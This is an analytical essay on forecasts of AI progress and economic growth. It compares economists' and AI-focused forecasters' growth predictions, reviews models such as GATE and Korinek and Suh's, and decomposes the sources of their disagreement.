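By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares these answers with the forecasts. The table shows the average probability each group gave to four AI results that came true. MATH contains competition problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long texts.

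| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so more. Language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, which probably explains most of the four errors, so they are hardly independent.

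The forecasters overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median domain expert predicted $3.50. It actually cost $7.50. Their median forecasts for how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air were 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes a year, respectively, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters on both questions, which made them less accurate.

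Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat either of two very simple methods, assuming no change and continuing the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change method, but it did not beat the trend. The institute says this was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

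### From AI forecasts to growth forecasts

None of the tournament's growth forecasts has been tested, because the question about growth above 15% runs until 2100. The resolved questions covered subjects such as AI benchmarks, weapons and energy, so they don't show whether people who underestimated AI are also underestimating its effect on growth.

AI can also score well on tests without raising economic output, since a model can win a mathematics medal before any firm has reorganised its work around it. AI progress has far exceeded the 2022 forecasts, but US growth, which has recently averaged 2.4%, has not been comparably surprising. The economic effects may simply take longer, but the record so far shows that forecasters can be wrong about AI progress without also being wrong about growth within a few years.

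Conditional forecasts, such as the economists' forecast of 3.3% growth for 2025–2029 under rapid progress, depend even less on correctly predicting AI progress. Suppose the economists gave that scenario far too low a probability, and the right probabilities were 90% for rapid progress and 10% for moderate progress. Their own scenario medians would then imply growth of about 3.2%. For growth to reach 15%, they would also have to be wrong about how AI affects the economy.

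Still, the record has some bearing on growth. It is a good reason to give rapid progress a higher probability than the superforecasters would, and some of them have since moved that way. It could also mean that forecasters anchor on the past, which would affect their growth forecasts too. But simple trend extrapolation did at least as well as the forecasters across the resolved questions, and it suits slow-moving quantities such as GDP growth, unless AI breaks the trend.

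The record also does not show whose long-run forecasts to trust. The institute found no significant correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of risks by 2100. More tournament questions resolve in 2030, and some are closer to economics, including labour force participation in OECD countries and the share of US GDP from software and information services.

### What data from 2026 can test

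The Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) provides an early benchmark for the 2025–2029 forecasts. Its 37 forecasters expected US real GDP to grow 2.5% in 2026, the same as the economists' median forecast for the five-year period. They expected growth at an annual rate of 2.6% in the first quarter.

Three months earlier, the professional forecasters had expected only 1.8% growth for the year. Their 0.7-point revision is larger than the 0.6-point gap between the economists' forecasts for slow and moderate AI progress. Ordinary economic news can therefore change a one-year forecast by more than the effect economists expect from a step up in AI progress.

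A few strong or weak quarters have little effect on a five-year average. If the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.5% in one of the twenty quarters and 2.5% in the others, the average would be 2.6%. A full year at 4.5% would raise it to 2.9%, still between the economists' forecasts for moderate and rapid progress. A boom in data-centre construction could produce such a year on its own.

Early productivity figures call for similar caution. The quarterly statistics measure output per hour, while most of the productivity forecasts are for total factor productivity (TFP). If firms buy a lot of computing equipment, output per hour can rise with no increase in TFP. It can also rise when demand picks up and firms get more work out of their existing staff.

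Even the complete five-year average may not show which scenario's growth forecast was closest. Suppose booms and slumps unrelated to AI typically push each year's growth about 1.5 percentage points above or below trend, independently of other years. They would then typically shift the five-year average by about 0.7 points (1.5 ÷ √5), slightly more than the gap between the slow and moderate forecasts. An average of 10% would clearly contradict the economists' medians, but 2.2% or 3.0% would be compatible with almost any view of AI's effect on growth in those years.

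## What AI-focused forecasters predict on the same measures

Economists' medians for growth range from 2.5% to 3.5%, far below the 15%, 18%, 23% and 30% that come up in discussions of AI. Most of those higher figures are either thresholds to which a researcher has attached a probability or results that a growth model produces under chosen assumptions, rather than forecasts of what will happen. A few AI-focused forecasters do personally expect growth that high, but others expect 5% or less.

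### Probabilities of explosive growth

In the report's conclusion, Davidson put the chance that world output will grow by more than 30% in some year before 2100 at more than 10%. This figure multiplies a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than one third that explosive growth follows. Davidson's best estimate of the chance of such growth, explained in an appendix, was about 30%.

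Both figures already allow for the possibility that such AI never arrives, in which case Davidson was most inclined to expect growth to slow. In 2021, Davidson was also somewhat sceptical that explosive growth would come within two decades, because economic data showed no early signs of it. Someone with these views could have given much the same forecast for 2025–2029 as the economists.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu say that if AI can do most or all of the tasks in the economy, explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not". On their scale, that phrase means a probability between 33% and 66%, and they think anything below 20% is unreasonably low.

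Their introduction instead gives about even odds to "widespread automation and subsequent explosive growth", which is a stronger claim because both events have to happen. If automation had an 80% chance, even odds for the pair would require about a 63% chance of explosive growth given automation (0.50 ÷ 0.80). The conditional version is the one to use, since they say in a footnote that they don't argue for the unconditional one. They also describe Davidson's 30% as conditional on advanced AI, although Davidson's text presents it as an overall probability.

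The 59% from Metaculus users is also conditional, on the arrival of human-level AI.

### Growth rates from models

The 18% figure comes from Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They simulated four paths for automation to illustrate their theory. In the baseline AGI scenario, the share of tasks that only people can do falls to zero over 20 years, and growth settles at 18% a year. In another, this takes five years, so growth speeds up sooner. Korinek explains in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that the scenarios differ mainly in how the complexity of work tasks is distributed. In one scenario, output grows by only about 2% a year.

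The 18% therefore describes an economy in which AI has already automated everything. It doesn't show how likely Korinek and Suh think that is.

Estimates this high are rare even among published studies of AI and growth. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 such studies. Twelve put AI's contribution between 0.07 and 2.8 percentage points a year, though they don't all measure the same thing. The other two estimates are 18%, from Korinek and Suh, and 30%, from a model called GATE. Korinek also co-wrote the study behind the 2.8-point estimate, which differs so much from the 18% because the two papers make different assumptions.

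GATE simulates a world economy in which more computing power lets AI automate more tasks, and part of the extra output pays for more computing power. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, released it in March 2025. According to Cunningham, world growth in the model reaches 30% a year by 2035 at the default settings. Epoch AI's announcement, *GATE* (2025), puts annual growth during the period of automation at 2 to 20 times the recent 3%, or roughly 6% to 60%.

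In GATE's default path, the world economy grows 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho, who worked on GATE, consider extremely unlikely. They put more weight on the general pattern, in which growth can pass 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, while growth above 30% requires AI to automate about 50–70% of them.

Another version of the model adds three assumptions that slow growth: firms capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors are unsure how far automation can go, and workers cannot move to other tasks. In this version, growth is 12% when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and it still becomes explosive around full automation.

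The model's dates deserve especially little trust because the boom it simulates for 2027 depends on investment that nobody made. The model's optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. Potlogea and Ho contrast this with the $500 billion committed to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, which is a fiftieth as much.

The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), identifies an upward bias from assuming that a single planner chooses all investment for the good of society and, unlike private firms, takes full account of how research benefits others. Leaving out progress in technologies other than AI lowers the model's predicted growth, while assuming that AI can replace workers in every task without needing robots raises it. In the model's documentation, Epoch AI describes the numerical predictions as much less reliable than the qualitative ones.

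### A 15% scenario converted to the economists' measure

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) allows a much better comparison with the economists' forecasts, because its model covers the United States up to the start of 2030. The Anthropic Institute published the working paper in September. In its three scenarios, growth in the final year is 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4%. Korinek, Jones and colleagues call the scenarios "not predictions" and give no probabilities for them.

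The economists forecast a five-year average, and in the model nearly all of AI's effect comes after 2027. The paper gives enough information to convert the figures. Without AI, the economy would grow 2% a year. In the extreme scenario, GDP at the start of 2030 is 32.4% above that path. Spread over the five years from 2025, this gives:

1.02 × 1.324^(1/5) ≈ 1.079

The scenario with 15.4% growth in its last year therefore averages about 7.9% growth. The same calculation gives 3.6% for the middle scenario and 2.3% for the modest one.

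The economists' median for 2025–2029 under rapid AI progress was 3.3%, close to the middle scenario. Converting the measure halves the headline number, but the extreme scenario is still well above 5.5%, the typical economist's 90th-percentile forecast. Most economists would consider that result very unlikely, even with rapid AI progress.

The extreme scenario also assumes less technological progress than its name suggests. In it, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, but the model leaves out any rapid advance in robotics.

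Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. They asked what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it, how much time it will save and how it will affect workers, then fed the median answers into the model. The result was close to the middle scenario. Members of the public in the study by Karger and colleagues forecast growth directly, and their median for 2025–2029 was 2.4%, more than a percentage point below that scenario's average. Either the model overstates the effect of AI's abilities, or people who forecast growth directly don't fully account for their own beliefs about AI. The two surveys were also conducted several months apart with different people, so the comparison is only suggestive.

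### What individuals say they expect

In *My excellent Conversation with Jack Clark* (Cowen, 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asked Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, for a best estimate of US growth ten years out. Karger and colleagues put almost the same question to economists. Clark gave 3% as the pessimistic case and about 5% as the optimistic one, and added that many other people would probably give higher numbers. Cowen replied that he hears 20 and 30 "all the time" and finds such figures absurd.

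Erdil, a co-author of both the GATE model and the paper with even odds of explosive growth, also does not personally predict that US growth will average 30% over the next ten years. In a statement that Cunningham quotes, Erdil explains that such growth would probably take longer to arrive and that the model could be wrong.

When Erdil and Besiroglu were launching Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, they told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about three decades away. This is consistent with the paper, because a person can think explosive growth is as likely as not once AI can replace workers and still expect ordinary growth until then.

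Others expect much faster growth. Dario Amodei expects 10–15% a year, and Bayesian Investor expects 32% a year for 2030–2050. One side in the bet between Moll, MacAskill and others evidently sees more than a 20% chance of 15% growth by the end of 2033.

### The forecasts side by side

In the table, "single year" means one year of fast enough growth meets the threshold. A dash means the figure is a growth rate, not the chance of passing a threshold.

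| Source | Economy | Measure | Threshold | Horizon | Condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, Karger and colleagues | US | Average growth | – | 2025–2029 | None | 2.5% |
| Same economists | US | Average growth | – | 2025–2029 | Rapid AI progress | 3.3% |
| Same economists | US | Average growth | – | 2045–2049 | None | 2.5% |
| Same economists | US | Average growth | – | 2045–2049 | Rapid AI progress | 3.5% |
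| Same economists | US | Average growth | 10% | 2045–2049 | Rapid AI progress | 5% chance |
| Jack Clark | US | Yearly growth | – | About 2035 | None | 3–5% |
| Bayesian Investor | US | Average growth | – | 2030–2050 | None | 32% |
| Bettors on fast growth | US | Growth per person, single year | 15% | To end of 2033 | None | Over 20% chance |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | US | Average growth | – | 2025–2029 | AI does almost half of cognitive work by 2030 | 7.9% |
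| Same scenario | US | Growth in final year | – | Year to start of 2030 | Same | 15.4% |
| Korinek and Suh, baseline AGI scenario | Model economy | Long-run growth | – | After full automation | AI automates all tasks within 20 years | 18% |
| GATE | World | Yearly growth | – | By 2035 | Default settings | 30% |
| Davidson | World | Single year | 30% | By 2100 | None | About 30% chance |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | World | Single year | 30% | By 2100 | AI can do most or all tasks | 33–66% chance |
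| Metaculus users | World | Single year | 30% | Within 15 years of human-level AI | Human-level AI arrives | 59% chance |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament follow-up | World | Single year | 15% | By 2100 | None | 3% chance |

### A false comparison

A claim that AI researchers expect growth of 30% and economists expect 2.5% would mix a figure from Erdil and Besiroglu with the economists' unconditional forecast for 2025–2029.

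Erdil and Besiroglu give roughly a 50% chance that growth will pass 30% at least once, if AI can replace human workers. Multiplying this by the chance that such AI arrives gives the overall chance. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave AGI an 80% chance before 2100, which would make the overall chance about 40% (0.80 × 50%). This is probably too high, because the panel's definition of AGI leaves out most physical work.

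The deadline is also much later. If the 40% were spread evenly from 2026 to 2100, only about 2 percentage points would fall before 2030. Someone who expects AGI around the middle of the century would assign even less to the years before 2030.

The remaining differences are in geography (the world or the United States) and time period (a single year or a five-year average). One year of 30% growth would raise the five-year average to only about 7.5%.

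Someone who fully accepted Erdil and Besiroglu's argument could therefore give a median forecast of 2.5% for 2025–2029, so the newspaper's two numbers are not evidence of disagreement.

Published charts contain similar mismatches. In a May 2026 commentary, AI Frontiers plotted US GDP to 2035 under a range of estimates and found a gap of nearly a quadrillion dollars between them. According to its notes, the chart uses GATE's growth rate for the world and Korinek and Suh's growth rate for a model economy to project US GDP. But Korinek and Suh's economy reaches steady growth of 18% only after AI has automated all work, which takes 20 years in their baseline AGI scenario, longer than the period the chart covers.

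In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) drew five paths for world GDP per person up to 2050, one of which ends in human extinction. They worked out the growth rates from numbers and verbal descriptions in other studies, so some of the rates may not appear in those studies.

### How much of the gap remains

Comparing forecasts of the same measure, US growth over the next decade or so, removes between none and nearly all of the gap between AI-focused forecasters and economists, depending on the forecaster. The apparent gap, between 30% and 2.5%, is 27.5 percentage points. Clark's range is only 0.5 to 2.5 points above the economists' median, so at least 90% of the gap disappears. The match is inexact because Clark was talking about roughly 2035 and the economists forecast periods before and after it, but they gave 2.5% for both.

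If Amodei meant the United States in a similar period, the remaining gap between his 10–15% and the economists' forecast is 7.5 to 12.5 percentage points. Bayesian Investor's 32% is for the same country as the economists' forecast, has no condition attached and is an average over twenty years, so differences in definition explain none of that gap.

Forecasts for this century are easier to compare, and they still differ widely. Davidson and the 2022 superforecasters both gave unconditional probabilities that world growth would reach a given threshold in at least one year up to 2100. Davidson gave about a 30% chance of 30% growth, while the superforecasters gave a 3% chance of 15% growth. The tenfold difference in probability understates their disagreement, because Davidson's threshold was twice as high.

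No one has asked a panel of economists for the probability of a year of explosive growth this century. The nearest figure, estimated from economists' answers, is a roughly 1–2% chance that US growth will average more than 10% in 2045–2049. That estimate is weak evidence about the chance of a single explosive year outside that period.

The people who published high figures are not a sample either, and many of them work together. Erdil and Besiroglu helped write GATE with Potlogea, Ho and Matthew Barnett, who has bet on explosive growth. Korinek reviewed Davidson's report, and Korinek and Davidson both commented on Erdil and Besiroglu's paper, which Davidson's employer helped fund. Counting each of these works as separate support for explosive growth would exaggerate how many people reached that view independently.

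Opinions within the group also vary widely. In a conversation that Epoch AI published, Barnett and Erdil described themselves as the organisation's optimistic and pessimistic poles. Barnett warned that even the optimistic case might not sound very optimistic to people who had heard Amodei's predictions.

The closest thing to a sample of AI-focused forecasters is the 52 AI experts whom Karger and colleagues surveyed. Even assuming rapid AI progress, their median growth forecast for 2045–2049 was 5.3%. That is closer to Clark's upper figure than to any growth rate in the models of full automation.

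## Whether the gap comes from views of AI or views of the economy

A forecaster who expects 30% growth and one who expects 2.5% may disagree about whether machines will soon do nearly all work. Or they may agree about AI but disagree about the economy, because the first thinks such machines would multiply output and the second thinks slow adoption and shortages would hold it back. Better tests of AI models could help settle a disagreement about AI, but would do little to settle one about the economy.

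Tom Cunningham, who compiled the list of 14 growth studies, thinks the disagreement is mostly "about the AI, not about the economics". By "the economics" Cunningham means AI's current economic impact, how fast people adopt it, and how easily its services can replace human ones. Karger and colleagues quoted this claim, tested it on their own data, and concluded that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy.

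### What the published studies assume

The best evidence for Cunningham's view is that the results of published studies closely follow their assumptions about what AI can do. According to Cunningham's summaries, Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect 20% of the tasks Americans do at work and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. With labour cost savings of 27% on each automated task, AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Korinek and Suh, who got 18% growth, assumed that machines would eventually do every task.

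Acemoglu assumes that 20% of tasks are exposed to AI, which is a view of AI, and that firms will automate 23% of those tasks, which is a view of the economy. If firms automated all the exposed tasks, the addition to growth would rise from 0.07 to only about 0.3 points a year (0.07 ÷ 0.23). Higher adoption alone therefore can't raise growth to 18%, and AI would have to be able to do far more.

Economic assumptions still matter among the cautious studies. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same kind of formula as Acemoglu but read the evidence on its inputs differently, and they got 0.68 percentage points a year, almost ten times Acemoglu's estimate. Still, the difference of 0.6 points is tiny compared with the gap between either study and Korinek and Suh's.

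Karger and colleagues write that Acemoglu's scepticism and the more optimistic models can partly be reconciled, because both rest on the same theory, applied to very different AI. But a study's assumptions are not necessarily its authors' beliefs. Someone can accept Korinek and Suh's result while thinking full automation unlikely, or reject it for economic reasons. The studies therefore show that assumptions about AI's capabilities can produce a huge gap, but not why people disagree.

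Cunningham's other notes have the same emphasis. *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (Cunningham, 2025) lists five needs that kept coming up in conversations at the Curve, an AI conference. One is more forecasts of economic impacts, and three are better theories, measurements and models of AI capabilities.

### Splitting the variance between two forecasters

Karger and colleagues tested the claim with a variance decomposition, which splits the variance in a set of possible outcomes into parts with different causes. Variance measures how spread out the outcomes are, and is calculated as their average squared distance from the mean.

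Two invented forecasters, A and B, illustrate the method. The slow and moderate scenarios form a single "slower" scenario. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if progress is rapid | Growth if progress is slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8.0% ± 0.9 | 2.0% ± 0.6 |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6.0% ± 0.9 | 2.4% ± 0.6 |

The average chance of rapid progress is 25%. A's probability of rapid progress is four times B's, so A counts four times as much in the rapid scenario, where average growth is 7.6% (0.8 × 8.0 + 0.2 × 6.0). In the slower scenario, A's weight is 0.4 and B's is 0.6, and average growth is 2.24%, which is 5.36 percentage points lower.

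The variance between scenarios depends on this gap and on how uncertain it is which scenario will happen:

0.25 × 0.75 × 5.36² ≈ 5.39

Disagreement about AI accounts for 0.65 of the 5.39. A's 40% and B's 10% are each 15 percentage points from the average of 25%, and (0.15 × 5.36)² is 0.65. The other 4.74 comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty about how fast AI will advance.

The rest of the variance is within the scenarios. Even if A and B knew that progress would be rapid, each would still be unsure about growth. Averaged over both scenarios, this uncertainty contributes 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6², or 0.47. They would also disagree, since A expects 8% and B 6%. This disagreement, together with the smaller one in the slower scenario, contributes 0.19.

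The four parts add up to 6.05. The table shows each part's share of the total, next to the shares Karger and colleagues found for economists' forecasts of GDP growth.

| Source of variance | Forecasters A and B | Economists, 2025–2029 | Economists, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities | 11% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
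| Each forecaster's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 8% | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 3% | 16.1% | 19.4% |

A and B disagree mostly about AI, as Cunningham's thesis predicts, but the real economists disagree mostly about how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario. In their forecasts for 2025–2029, that disagreement accounts for roughly fifty times as much variance as disagreement about how likely rapid AI progress is.

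More than four-fifths of the variance comes from individual economists' uncertainty rather than disagreement between them, and nearly all of that uncertainty would remain if they knew which scenario would occur.

The total standard deviation for 2025–2029 is 1.49 percentage points of growth. Disagreement within scenarios alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.6 points (1.49 × √0.161), and disagreement about the probabilities alone would produce about 0.08. Both are very small compared with the 27.5-point gap between 2.5% and 30%.

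### Why disagreement about AI counts for so little

The economists disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is, but this hardly affects the variance of their growth forecasts because they think rapid progress would make little difference to growth.

This is because A and B's disagreement about AI was multiplied by the 5.36-point gap between the scenarios' average growth rates, whereas the published shares imply a gap of only about 1 point for the economists. Those shares also imply that a typical economist's probability for rapid progress is about 8 percentage points from the average. Multiplying the two gives the 0.08-point figure above.

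If the economists kept the same probabilities but expected rapid progress to add about 7 points to growth instead of 1, disagreement about AI would produce a standard deviation of roughly 0.6 points, as much as disagreement within the scenarios does. If they expected it to add 27 points, disagreement about AI would produce a standard deviation of more than 2 points, far more than disagreement within the scenarios does.

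The 0.3% reflects economists' shared belief that even very capable AI would raise growth only modestly, not similar views of AI. That belief is mostly about the economy, which supports Karger and colleagues' conclusion about economists. But it also means the same method could support Cunningham if the people surveyed believed in explosive growth.

In a simpler check, Karger and colleagues split the economists into those who gave rapid progress an above-median probability and those who gave it a lower one. The first group forecast 2.6% growth for 2025–2029 and the second 2.2%. This 0.4-point difference is larger than the decomposition would suggest, but the groups contained only 29 and 37 people and their forecasts overlapped heavily. When asked about growth if AI progress was rapid, the first group forecast slightly less than the second, 3.3% compared with 3.5%. Economists who think rapid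 AI progress is more likely do not seem to generally expect a larger boom from it.

### Views of AI that look like views of the economy

Economists can disagree within a scenario for reasons other than AI's effect on the economy. Only 5.6 of the 16.1 percentage points come from the rapid scenario. The other 10.5 come from the combined slow and moderate scenario, where two economists with identical views of AI could forecast growth of 1.5% and 3% because they disagree about trade policy, immigration or ageing.

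Combining the slow and moderate scenarios also hides some disagreement about AI. The economists disagreed most about the probability of slow progress, which a quarter of them put at 16.8% or less and another quarter put at 60% or more. Someone who thinks slow progress is likely will forecast less growth in the combined scenario than someone who expects moderate progress, and the difference will look like a disagreement about the economy.

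This effect is probably small. If the probabilities for slow progress roughly follow a bell curve, those quartiles imply a standard deviation of about 32 percentage points. The economists' growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress differ by only 0.6 points, so the hidden disagreement amounts to about 0.2 points of growth (0.32 × 0.6), or just under 2% of the total variance. Counting it as disagreement about AI would raise that share from 0.3% to about 2% and leave about 14% for everything else.

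A more serious problem is that respondents may have imagined different AI within the same scenario. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this could make disagreement about AI look like disagreement about economics, which would weaken their case against Cunningham.

They think the effect was limited, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same direction. They add that economists gave most weight to reasons such as past growth rates, adoption lags and policy responses, which have more to do with beliefs about economies and institutions than with a particular level of AI.

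The second reply is stronger than the first. People who all assume faster progress in software than in robotics can still differ a lot in how far they think each has advanced. But the written reasons don't settle the matter either, since an economist who pictures a fairly weak AI could also mention slow adoption.

The employment forecasts suggest that some economists pictured different futures under the same scenario. Sixteen of 66 economists forecast growth of at least 5% for 2025–2029 under rapid progress. In that scenario, their median forecast for the share of adults working or looking for work in 2050 was 46.6%, compared with 58% among the other economists. The 16 may have imagined AI that could replace more people, or they may have thought the same AI would replace more people, but the survey provides no way to tell which.

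The problem is worse for later years, because the scenarios describe AI only up to the end of 2030. Bayesian Investor suspects that respondents' assumptions about early 2030 differed too little to explain much disagreement, but thinks their assumptions about later years differed widely. The blogger expected AI to replace most human labour in the 2030s. An economist who expected it to stall in 2031 would disagree with the blogger about AI, but within each scenario their different growth forecasts for 2045–2049 would look like a disagreement about economics. The 19.4% for the later period is therefore weaker evidence than the 16.1% for the earlier one.

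For 2025–2029, the blogger's view partly supports Karger and colleagues. The blogger found it plausible that most of the disagreement with the median participant about 2030 was over how quickly AI would spread, but also thinks such disagreements must partly be about capabilities, since very capable AI could speed up its own adoption.

### People outside the sample

The variance decomposition explains why economists disagree with one another, but not why they disagree with people who expect 30% growth, since those people are not in the data. Suppose every economist gives rapid progress a 10% chance, everyone at some AI company gives it 90%, and both groups expect the same growth if it happens. A decomposition within either group would show no disagreement about AI, even though AI is the only thing the two groups disagree about.

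The results for the study's AI experts are similar to those for the economists. Disagreement within scenarios accounted for 14.3% of the variance in the AI experts' growth forecasts for 2025–2029, and disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities accounted for 0.5%. For 2045–2049, the shares were 31.1% and 0.4%. This makes it less likely that the result is specific to economists. But the AI experts' median growth forecast for 2045–2049 under rapid progress was 5.3%, so this group also includes few people with extreme views.

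Two choices in the analysis reduced the influence of the few respondents who expect rapid AI progress to change growth a lot. Karger and colleagues capped growth rates at 10%, so a respondent who expected 30% growth under rapid progress affected the variance much less than they otherwise would have. They also left out people whose unconditional and rapid-scenario answers contradicted each other. For GDP growth in 2025–2029, this removed 7% of the economists and 22% of the AI experts. A contradiction is most likely when someone thinks rapid progress is fairly probable and expects it to change growth a lot, but gives a narrow overall range. Disagreement about AI would matter most for these people, so leaving them out probably made it look less important.

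Karger and colleagues think differences in beliefs about AI capabilities could explain some, but not all, of the gap between their respondents and the most optimistic people in the industry. They draw a firm conclusion only about disagreement among economists, and good evidence supports it.

### Swapping one group's answers for another's

A more direct way to study the gap is to replace either one group's probabilities or its growth rates with the other's. This is possible for the economists and the AI experts because both answered the same questions. For 2045–2049, the economists' median growth forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were 2.0%, 2.8% and 3.5%, and the AI experts' were 2.6%, 4.0% and 5.3%. The table weights each set of medians by each group's average probabilities of the three scenarios.

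| | Economists' probabilities | AI experts' probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' growth forecasts | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| AI experts' growth forecasts | 3.6% | 3.7% |

The two groups in this study disagree about growth in each scenario, not about which scenario will happen. Replacing the economists' probabilities with the AI experts' barely changes the economists' overall growth forecast, while replacing their growth forecasts for each scenario raises it by about a percentage point, nearly the whole difference between the groups. Averaging medians like this is crude, but the difference between the two results is too large for that to matter much.

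The same swap can be made with the probabilities from the blogger Bayesian Investor, who gave slow progress a 3% chance, moderate progress 48% and rapid progress 49%. No other superforecaster in the study gave rapid progress such a high probability. Combining these probabilities with the economists' growth rates gives a growth forecast of 3.1% for 2045–2049. The blogger's own forecast for 2030–2050 was 32%, with a 10th percentile of 11%. Different probabilities for AI in 2030 therefore explain about half a point of a gap of more than 29 points.

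Some of the remaining 29 points come from the blogger's expectation that AI would keep improving long after 2030, rather than from views of the economy. But to get close to 32%, the economists would have to change their forecasts for each scenario, not just their views of AI progress up to 2030.

### What it would take to reach 30%

If the economists became certain of rapid progress, their forecast for 2025–2029 would rise only from 2.5% to 3.3%.

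Suppose instead that they kept their 14% probability but expected growth of 30% a year under rapid progress. This is a deliberately extreme assumption, since five years of such growth would make the economy 3.7 times as large. The average would become:

0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 30% ≈ 6.2%

| | 14% chance of rapid progress | Rapid progress certain |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3% growth if progress is rapid | 2.5% | 3.3% |
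| 30% growth if progress is rapid | 6.2% | 30% |

Changing the economists' view of AI adds 0.8 points, and changing their view of its effects adds 3.7. Changing both adds 27.5, so most of the gap comes from the combination of the two views rather than from either one alone.

The share of the gap due to each explanation depends on which belief changes first, even though the economists' starting and final beliefs are the same in either order. If they first become certain of rapid progress and then accept 30% growth, the change in their view of AI accounts for only 3% of the gap. If they accept 30% growth first, becoming certain of rapid progress then adds almost 24 points, or 86% of the gap.

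This largely reconciles Cunningham with Karger and colleagues. People who already think very capable AI would bring explosive growth mainly disagree about how soon that AI will arrive. Ege Erdil, for example, considers explosive growth about as likely as not once AI can do most work, but has put AGI about three decades away. Someone who agreed with Erdil about the economics but expected AGI in 2028 would make a very different forecast for the 2030s. Most economists don't expect explosive growth even from very capable AI. As long as they expect 3.3% growth under rapid progress, news about AI capabilities should hardly change their forecasts.

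A less extreme assumption about growth under rapid AI progress gives a similar but smaller result. The extreme scenario in the working paper by Korinek, Jones and colleagues averages about 7.9% growth over the same five years. If the economists expected that much growth under rapid progress, their average forecast would rise to 3.1% at the probability they currently give rapid progress, and to 7.9% if they were certain of it.

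### How medians hide a possible boom

The 6.2% is a mean, but the surveys report medians, and the same change in beliefs would barely move a median. In the study's pooled forecasts, growth under slow or moderate progress has a standard deviation of 1.36 points. The table assumes that this growth follows a normal curve centred on 2.3%, and that growth under rapid progress is centred on 30% with a standard deviation of 5 points. It shows how one person's overall forecast would change with the probability they give to rapid progress.

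| Chance of rapid progress | Mean forecast | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 14% | 6.2% | 2.6% |
| 30% | 10.6% | 3.1% |
| 45% | 14.8% | 4.1% |
| 55% | 17.5% | 23% |

If rapid progress has a 14% probability, the median is only 0.3 points higher than if rapid progress were impossible. An economist who rounds to the nearest half point would answer 2.5% in both cases. The median stays low until the boom is more likely than not, then rises sharply.

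The economists forecast growth of 3.3% in the rapid scenario and 2.5% unconditionally. The 3.3% forecast is better evidence that they doubt explosive growth, because it already assumes the rapid AI progress whose likelihood is disputed.

The jump can also make a small disagreement look large. Two people who assign rapid progress probabilities of 45% and 55%, and agree about everything else, would have medians of 4.1% and 23%, but means of 14.8% and 17.5%.

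## The economists' reasons for modest growth, and the replies

Even when economists assume that AI will surpass people at most tasks by 2030, their median growth forecasts are only 3.3% and 3.5%. Karger and colleagues asked respondents to explain their forecasts in writing. They used a language model to list the recurring reasons, corrected the list by hand, and had a second model tag each mention so they could compare the groups.

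Economists most often explained modest growth by saying that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly. They also cited trade wars, climate change, an ageing population, lower immigration, and limits on energy, chips and data-centre construction. The other groups gave broadly similar reasons.

| Group | Explaining GDP growth | Explaining TFP growth |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | Slow spread is the most common reason for expecting modest gains | Mostly start from past TFP growth in the slow scenario |
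| Superforecasters | Past growth is their main reason, unlike in any other group | Past TFP growth is their main reason; they mention diminishing returns from AI more often than economists do |
| AI policy researchers | Mention an AI investment bubble more often than any other group | Put less weight on past trends than other groups |
| AI company staff | Much the same reasons as the others | Mention diminishing returns from AI more often than economists do |

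How often a reason appears doesn't show how much it influenced anyone's forecast, but reasons and forecasts seem loosely connected. People with low forecasts wrote more about economic and political headwinds and less about extreme outcomes from rapid AI progress.

### Slow adoption

Economists compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which all took decades to raise productivity measurably. One wrote that the typical manufacturer needed 50 years to switch to electricity, and expected AI to spread faster, but not fast enough to change growth dramatically within five years. Another thought the lag for AI would be shorter than the usual two to four decades because most users can rent AI from companies that own the data centres instead of building anything themselves.

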